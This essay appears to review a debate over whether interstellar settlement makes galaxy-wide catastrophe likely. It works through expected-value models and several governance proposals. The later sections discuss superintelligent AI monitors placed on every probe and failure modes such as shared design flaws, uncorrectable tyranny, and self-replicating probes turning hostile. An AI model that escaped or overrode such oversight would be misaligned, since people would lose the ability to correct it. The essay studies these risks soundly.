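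Chu objected that humanity is still here. It took about 4.5 billion years for a civilisation to appear on Earth, and the universe is 13.8 billion years old, so others could have appeared up to nine billion years earlier. Chu assumed that filling a galaxy takes about 100 million years, so aliens or their disasters should have reached Earth by now. Chu suggested that humanity may be alone in the galaxy, or that the risks are overblown, but thought it more likely that benign aliens are already nearby and probably protecting the galaxy.

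Stone replied that if aliens had already emerged, they would have killed us, so we could only find ourselves in a universe where they had not. This is a good reason not to treat our survival as simple evidence of safety. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* gets around this problem by using the date of Earth's formation to put an upper limit on how often cosmic catastrophes happen. If they were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe had time to arrive. Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which would be surprisingly late if catastrophes were common. This somewhat supports Chu's objection, although it can't rule out a danger from civilisations that are only now developing the necessary technology.

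Chu also pointed out that most galactic x-risks can't travel faster than light, so many could have started far away without having reached us yet. Our survival therefore rules out nearby aliens who started one long ago, but not careful neighbours, whom Chu called "Gardeners", or aliens who expand slowly. Stone is right that one careless civilisation is enough, but only if it is close enough for the disaster to reach us. Jelle Donders noted that in 100 to 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will cut off our local group of galaxies from disasters elsewhere.

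So the existence of aliens somewhere doesn't imply that humanity has no long-term future. If it did, staying at home wouldn't save humanity.

### What "probably" means

Stone commented that "probably" meant just over 50%. This confused Mo Putera, who asked how it fitted with a list of threats that was "extremely likely" to contain a real and fatal one. Putera wondered whether the whole list had moved Stone's estimate by only 10%, but Stone did not reply.

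The two numbers can be consistent if the lower one also accounts for the chance that prevention succeeds. If there is a 95% chance that a galactic x-risk is possible and fatal, and a 53% chance that prevention fails, the total risk is just over 50%, even if a disaster is practically certain without prevention. Stone did tell Lukas Finnveden that people would hopefully find solutions if interstellar settlement were predictably fatal.

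Stone's later range of 20% to 70%, given in *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, makes the title harder to defend. At 70%, doom is more likely than not only if prevention fails more than 71% of the time. Below 50%, the title's "probably" would be wrong even if prevention always failed.

The two readings Dan Keys distinguished also have different implications. If more than half of very large civilisations destroy themselves but many survive, something must separate them, such as better governance or luck. If it is probable that almost all of them destroy themselves, the main uncertainty is about the universe they share. The cumulative formula points towards the second reading, because the same laws of physics apply to everyone and enough attempts turn a small chance into near certainty. Keys thought this reading would make the expected value of humanity's future much lower. But at Stone's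 figure of just over 50%, both readings give a single civilisation about the same odds, and they differ more in what it can do to change those odds.

### The value of preventing extinction now

David Mathers called the argument "very bad news for longtermism if correct". Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and much of its case for preventing extinction depends on how much value that future could hold. If a galactic civilisation is likely to destroy itself, there is less to gain from humanity surviving long enough to build one.

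The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, had already made a similar argument about persistent risk in general. Thorstad extended a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is

V = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth only four times as much as one century if the risk is 20% per century, but nearly a thousand times as much if the risk is 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f times the value of one century, so even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than one extra century.

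Reducing risk is worth more if later centuries are more valuable, but high risk still takes away most of that gain. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the argument, considers a future whose value grows with the square of time. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about five million times the value of the present century if the risk per century is 0.02%, but only 4.5 times if it is 20%.

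Thorstad argues that people who think current risk is high can best defend the astronomical value of reducing it by adopting the "time of perils" hypothesis that risk will soon fall very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. Matthew Rendall's reply to Thorstad, *Space settlement and the time of perils*, begins with the suspicion that humanity won't survive in the long run without "a real game-changer". Settling space is an obvious candidate, but Stone's argument implies that it could make risk rise again.

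Settling more systems also makes each century more valuable, however. Suppose one settled system is worth s per century. Then N systems are worth Ns, and their combined risk is about Np as long as this is small. Putting these into Thorstad's formula gives

V ≈ Ns/(Np) = s/p.

The expected value of the future doesn't depend on the number of systems settled. If p is one in a billion, the expected future is worth about a billion times as much as one system for one century, whether 100 million systems last ten centuries on average or one system lasts a billion centuries. This is the worst case that Ord described, in which settling other systems might not add any expected value. But the Sun won't last for another billion centuries (100 billion years), and a single planet also faces local disasters, so a galactic civilisation could still be worth more than one that never left home, even if it is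 short-lived.

Mathers is still right that the loss would be large, since the future would be worth ten million times as much if 100 million systems could instead last for ten billion years. But even a billion system-centuries would be a lot to lose, so on these numbers preventing extinction now remains very valuable.

Permanently reducing p would also be valuable, since halving it would double the expected value of the future. Stone's solution depends on a system of governance that lasts for millions of years, but Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today to reduce existential risk will last, or leave successors, for that long.

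## Governing settlement before the first ship leaves

Stone's answer to the danger is a system of governance that goes wherever people go. Stone sets six requirements for it:

1. It spreads ahead of human civilisation, or at least with it, through every part of the universe that humanity can affect.
2. Nobody can overthrow, manipulate, sidestep or avoid it.
3. It knows every possible route to a galactic x-risk or to astronomical suffering.
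4. It can observe any activity that might lead to either.
5. It has the power to stop anyone from starting either.
6. It can identify emerging alien civilisations and become part of them or work with them.

Stone writes that requirements 3 to 5 "basically describe God", because a system that met them would be all-knowing and all-powerful. Humanity might therefore have to create a God-like being, or at least a superintelligence, before it settles other stars. Stone doesn't think anything less capable could foresee what hundreds of millions of star systems might do over billions of years.

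Complete knowledge may be the hardest requirement to meet before departure, since Stone also thinks that most galactic x-risks are still undiscovered. Stone told the commenter Aviel Parrack that a central authority could revise the system as knowledge advanced, "like a software update expanding at the speed of light". But if somebody in a distant settlement found a new way to trigger vacuum decay and did so at once, no warning could reach anyone else before the bubble did. The local part of the system would have to recognise the danger by itself.

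Stone includes astronomical suffering because a civilisation locked into it with no way out would be "literally the worst possible scenario", and in some cases worse than a galactic x-risk. Preventing such suffering would also remove what Stone considers the most likely motive for starting a galactic x-risk. Stone suggests a "back door" that would allow a galactic x-risk if the system failed to prevent astronomical suffering. This seems very dangerous, because anyone who could fake the evidence of suffering could use the back door to destroy the galaxy.

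The system might also cause suffering itself. Stone admits that it sounds authoritarian, and hopes that a long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity settles its aims before taking irreversible steps, could reconcile it with freedom or find an alternative. Stone adds that humanity may become so wise that none of its descendants would ever start a galactic x-risk. Until then, the second requirement is a serious problem, because nobody could correct a ruler that cannot be overthrown if it turned out to be cruel or mistaken.

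### Could the first ship leave too early?

Stone wants the system ready before the first interstellar mission because that mission may start an expansion that nobody can stop. In June 2025, Stone cited Metaculus forecasts that gave a 25% chance of such a mission by 2116 and a 50% chance by 2248. These forecasts count only missions with people on board, so a self-replicating probe could start the expansion earlier. AI progress by late 2026 makes it likely that superintelligence will arrive before the first mission. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, and in 2040 if the US and China delayed it.

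In replies on LessWrong, Stone argues that the first ship might come from explosive technological growth set off by transformative AI, rather than from ordinary progress. Such AI would presumably come before superintelligence, Stone says, so humanity might be able to launch a mission in the interval. Stone told Lukas Finnveden that this kind of AI might speed up technology without making people much wiser.

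A short interval would give the ship only a small head start, and Stone concedes that later ships could probably catch up. At a tenth of the speed of light, a ship takes about 42 years to reach the nearest star, 4.2 light years away. At half the speed of light it takes a little over eight years, so the faster ship could leave 33 years later and still arrive first. In general, if the first ship travels at speed v₁ and a second one follows T years later at speed v₂, they meet at a distance of

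d = T × v₁v₂ / (v₂ − v₁),

where d is in light years and the speeds are fractions of the speed of light. If the first ship travels at 99% of the speed of light and the second follows ten years later at 99.9%, they meet only after about 1,100 light years. Stone's concession therefore works well for slow early missions, but not for fast ones. Stone also thinks humanity could quite easily launch an operation to settle the whole reachable universe, and ships sent in every direction at close to the speed of light would be practically impossible to recall.

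Catching the settlers might not be enough either. Stone thinks they would probably accept an invitation to join the system, but warns that they might resist being governed by an AI and might be able to defend themselves.

Several commenters think the first ship will leave too late for these questions to matter. Finnveden expects settlement to be so slow and difficult that people will first have very capable AI and plenty of time to find solutions, provided they solve alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend). Sharmake expects a superintelligence to take over the world before humanity spreads through space, because building AI that can develop space is much easier than developing space without AI. Sharmake also expects AI to progress too fast for rogue settlers to get out of reach.

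A commenter on LessWrong argued that a superintelligence would control all the matter in settled regions long before an interstellar civilisation existed, so nobody there could carry out a dangerous experiment, and that distributed backups could restore whatever a local accident destroyed. Stone agreed that superintelligence would almost certainly come first, but replied that the important moment is when an interstellar civilisation becomes inevitable, which could be the first launch. Stone added that backups don't help much against disasters that spread by themselves.

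Even if superintelligence comes first, someone must still use it to control launches. If several rival states or companies had superintelligence, any of them might send ships before the others agreed on rules. In another LessWrong comment, Stone worried that the actor most likely to dominate space is not the one most likely to have good values, so early interstellar travel could lock in bad values.

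The case for a ban is strongest in a world like that, but a ban would also be hardest to enforce there. Stone's original post calls for one outright, but on LessWrong Stone described avoiding interstellar travel as "more of a personal preference than a strong opinion". The weaker position is more consistent with the concession about catching up.

### Monitors on every ship

Commenting on the EA Forum, Buck thought the title claim was false because people would probably find some way to enforce laws, such as sending AI monitors with the settlers to "force them not to do stuff". This would meet Stone's central demand that governance travel with the settlers. Buck and Stone disagree mainly about whether people will arrange this without a campaign to delay interstellar travel.

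*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, develops a similar idea in detail, drawing on Stone's catalogue of threats and a supplement to *AI 2040*. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent nightwatchman that remained more powerful than anyone else in the new colony. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which protects people and property, enforces contracts and does little else. The nightwatchman would watch for large industrial projects and new AI systems, prevent a short list of forbidden acts, and let no probe leave without a copy of itself. The colonists would otherwise govern themselves.

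Putting a nightwatchman in each system allows it to act without waiting for news from elsewhere, which might take millions of years to arrive from another galaxy. Punishment would also be too late if the crime had already destroyed everyone. But each nightwatchman has to be almost perfect. To keep the total risk at 1% for 100 million systems over a million centuries, the chance that a nightwatchman fails and somebody then starts a disaster must be no more than one in 10¹⁶ per system per century.

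Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software could provide this reliability. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, but it can't prove that the specification covers every danger. The nightwatchman would therefore still need the complete knowledge that Stone says is required.

Identical nightwatchmen would also share any flaw. Forethought suggests using several designs, but notes that this makes it more likely that at least one is defective. If each design independently had a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, using ten of them would raise the chance of at least one flaw to about 9.6%. A single design is therefore safer against vacuum decay, where one failure anywhere is enough to cause a catastrophe, but using several is safer if the main fear is that the nightwatchmen will become tyrants, because a flaw in one design would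 not ruin every settlement.

Forethought acknowledges that the plan could lock in bad rules and would require extensive surveillance. It would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow code. The nightwatchmen might switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried the settled galaxies out of one another's reach. A disaster in one galaxy could then no longer destroy the others, though nobody could stop astronomical suffering there.

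In the comments on Stone's post, Jacob Watts thought that making a God would be a bad solution and instead proposed a distributed AI system that would look only for superweapons, immediately delete irrelevant information, and alert others rather than act by itself. Stone asked whether somebody could trigger vacuum decay before the alert went out and a response arrived. If the nearest neighbours were five light years away, help would take at least ten years to arrive. Stone thought the plan would work if settlements could communicate almost instantly, perhaps through wormholes or quantum coupling, but nobody knows how to do this.

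Watts accepted that enforcement might have to be powerful and local, which could make privacy hard to preserve. Watts still hoped for a special-purpose tool that local police could use only against superweapons. Neighbours might bomb or invade any place that couldn't prove it had one. This is close to Forethought's nightwatchman, except that local people would operate it.

By February 2026 Stone considered Watts's original idea practical, because monitors might notice a dangerous project long before construction began. Early detection would answer the objection about delay if the project took decades and was hard to hide. That is probably true of an accelerator the size of a solar system, but it might not be true of a small device.

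### Ord's limited settlements

Toby Ord's common constitution would not prevent accidents, so he suggested making almost all settlements incapable of causing galaxy-wide harm. Some might have no people and only collect energy or generate happiness. Others might be happy societies with little technology, or virtual worlds whose inhabitants cannot affect anything outside. Alternatively, humanity could identify all the correlated risks in advance and build several layers of protection against each.

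These settlements would let humanity use many stars without multiplying the risk by the number of stars. But they need to stay limited for as long as they last. A society with little technology today might develop more in ten thousand years, and somebody has to maintain the machines that run a virtual world. Unless the limits are physically impossible to remove, Ord's proposal also needs an enforcer, though perhaps a much less intrusive one.

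### Governance even if defenders win

Aviel Parrack had long opposed strong space governance for fear of tyranny, but came to think it would be necessary even if defenders had a lasting advantage over attackers. If a settlement can defend itself against any attack, its rulers can torture its inhabitants without fear of outside intervention. Drawing on Joe Carlsmith's talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, Parrack also argued that without restraints, settlements that devote everything to growth will gradually outcompete those that spend resources on art or beautiful buildings. Parrack thought strong governance would be unnecessary only if good societies reliably won this competition, and considered that unlikely.

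This is a good argument for governance, but it concerns suffering and wasted potential. It gives people who reject Stone's speculative physics a separate reason to set rules before settlement begins.

To reduce the risk of tyranny, Parrack would give the power of enforcement to "servant angels", highly capable AI systems with few privileges, transparent workings and tight limits on what they may do. Everyone else would have a lot of freedom but no means to overpower the angels. Parrack preferred this to building a benevolent god because people could improve the system gradually and give it more power only as they came to trust it.

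Stone was hopeful about tying power to goodness, but pointed out that the result depends on what people mean by goodness, a question better engineering wouldn't settle. A system that valued all life might fill the universe with suffering animals, and a utilitarian one might fill it with "happiness machines".

### Cooperation without communication

Sharmake was most uncertain whether acausal trade could replace ordinary government across interstellar distances. In acausal trade, two parties cooperate by predicting each other instead of communicating. Each might simulate the other in detail, work out what it wants, and provide some of it, expecting the other to do the same. If this worked well enough, settlements could keep an agreement not to run dangerous experiments without waiting years for messages. OscarD also thought acausal trade might be crucial.

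Stone found the idea interesting but too uncertain to rely on, and couldn't imagine humanity doing it before developing superintelligence. Stone also thought other spacefaring civilisations might systematically eliminate their rivals instead of trading with them. Sharmake replied that humanity is probably alone in the observable universe, so only its descendants would need to take part.

Every settlement would have to take part, though, as Sharmake accepted for any risk that nobody can defend against. Acausal trade depends on each side wanting something that the other can provide. Somebody who wants to end all life in the galaxy has little reason to make a deal, and predicting their plans accurately would not stop them. Acausal trade might help settlements that already want to cooperate, but the rest would still require enforcement.

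### The vulnerable universe

Stone returned to possible solutions in *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, prompted by Bentham's Bulldog, whose blog post had named the argument "the Vulnerable Universe hypothesis". The name echoes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which describes a vulnerable world as one in which some level of technology almost certainly leads to the devastation of civilisation by default. For example, do-it-yourself biology tools might allow anyone with basic training to kill millions.

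Bostrom worried about a default condition that combines limited ability to prevent crimes in advance, weak global governance and people with very different motives. Interstellar settlement would make all three harder to change. Bostrom's remedy is much stronger preventive policing and global governance, and Stone's six requirements extend this to the galaxy. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, Hanson (2018) doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warned of the dangers of relying too much on governance.

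Stone now says that the original post's solution "wasn't a very good plan". The sequel instead starts from three features of actors in space that together make a galactic x-risk inevitable: they are powerful enough to start one, divergent in their values and decisions, and abundant. Removing any of these reduces the danger. In the earlier formula, limiting power lowers p, the risk from each system, and limiting abundance lowers N, the number of systems. Reducing divergence undermines the assumption that the actors' choices are independent. Stone wants a plan that reduces the danger while still using most of the universe's resources for good, avoiding astronomical suffering and preserving free will.

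A law could cap each civilisation's resources below the smallest amount needed to start a galactic x-risk. Only an enforcer would be allowed to own more, and it could use the surplus for good causes when it wasn't needed for enforcement. But the enforcer might become corrupt or start a galactic x-risk itself, and Stone thinks its power to monitor communications and eliminate civilisations that expand too far is "in deep tension with free will". Several civilisations could also pool their resources to reach the threshold. A lower cap would make this harder but restrict everyone more. If the cap were a hundredth of the threshold, at least a hundred civilisations would have to conspire.

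Resource limits only work against disasters that take enormous resources to start. Stone accepts that such limits wouldn't stop self-replicating machines or memetic hazards, the dangerously contagious ideas on Stone's 2026 list. The limits might not stop vacuum decay either. Stone assumes that triggering it would take at least the energy of a star. But if the obstacle is precision, as it would be for the route through the Higgs field, the enforcer would have to control equipment and knowledge instead of energy.

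Stone thinks divergence is probably the easiest feature to change. Humanity could send similar AI systems to every star and update them from a central location as people learned more about physics or ethics. But a mistake or takeover at the centre could then spread everywhere.

Civilisations might also converge without central control. If there are objective moral truths, as moral realism holds, advanced civilisations might all discover them. Shared evolutionary pressures, strategic incentives or similar AI designs could have a similar but weaker effect. Stone considers moral convergence perhaps one of the strongest reasons to be less alarmed, since civilisations would only need to agree not to risk destroying everything. But the agreement would have to be almost universal, because even if 99.9999% of 100 million systems accepted it, 100 would not. Civilisations might also converge on the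 view that it is right to end a galaxy full of suffering, which would make matters much worse.

To limit the number of civilizations, humanity could send machines to collect resources from other stars without allowing independent settlers to live there. People could flourish at home, perhaps in digital form. This plan would give up the diversity and independent backups that settlements would provide. The machines would also have to remain under control for millions of years. If they copy themselves as they spread, as von Neumann probes do, a fault or hostile redesign could turn them into one of the threats the plan is meant to prevent. Stone also notes that restraint could leave humanity with little influence if aliens exist.

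Stone doesn't choose between these plans, partly to avoid locking in a particular long-term goal. In Stone's view, any plan made now is "extremely likely to be very bad", and an aligned superintelligence would replace it. Stone therefore considers the most tractable work on the problem to be AI alignment and efforts to reach "viatopia", a state in which humanity can think carefully about its future with the best available tools. Finnveden similarly thinks that people with aligned AI and enough time would find a solution. In the sequel, Stone doesn't repeat the call for a ban but still warns that spreading to many stars "without a great plan" would probably make a galaxy-wide catastrophe more likely.
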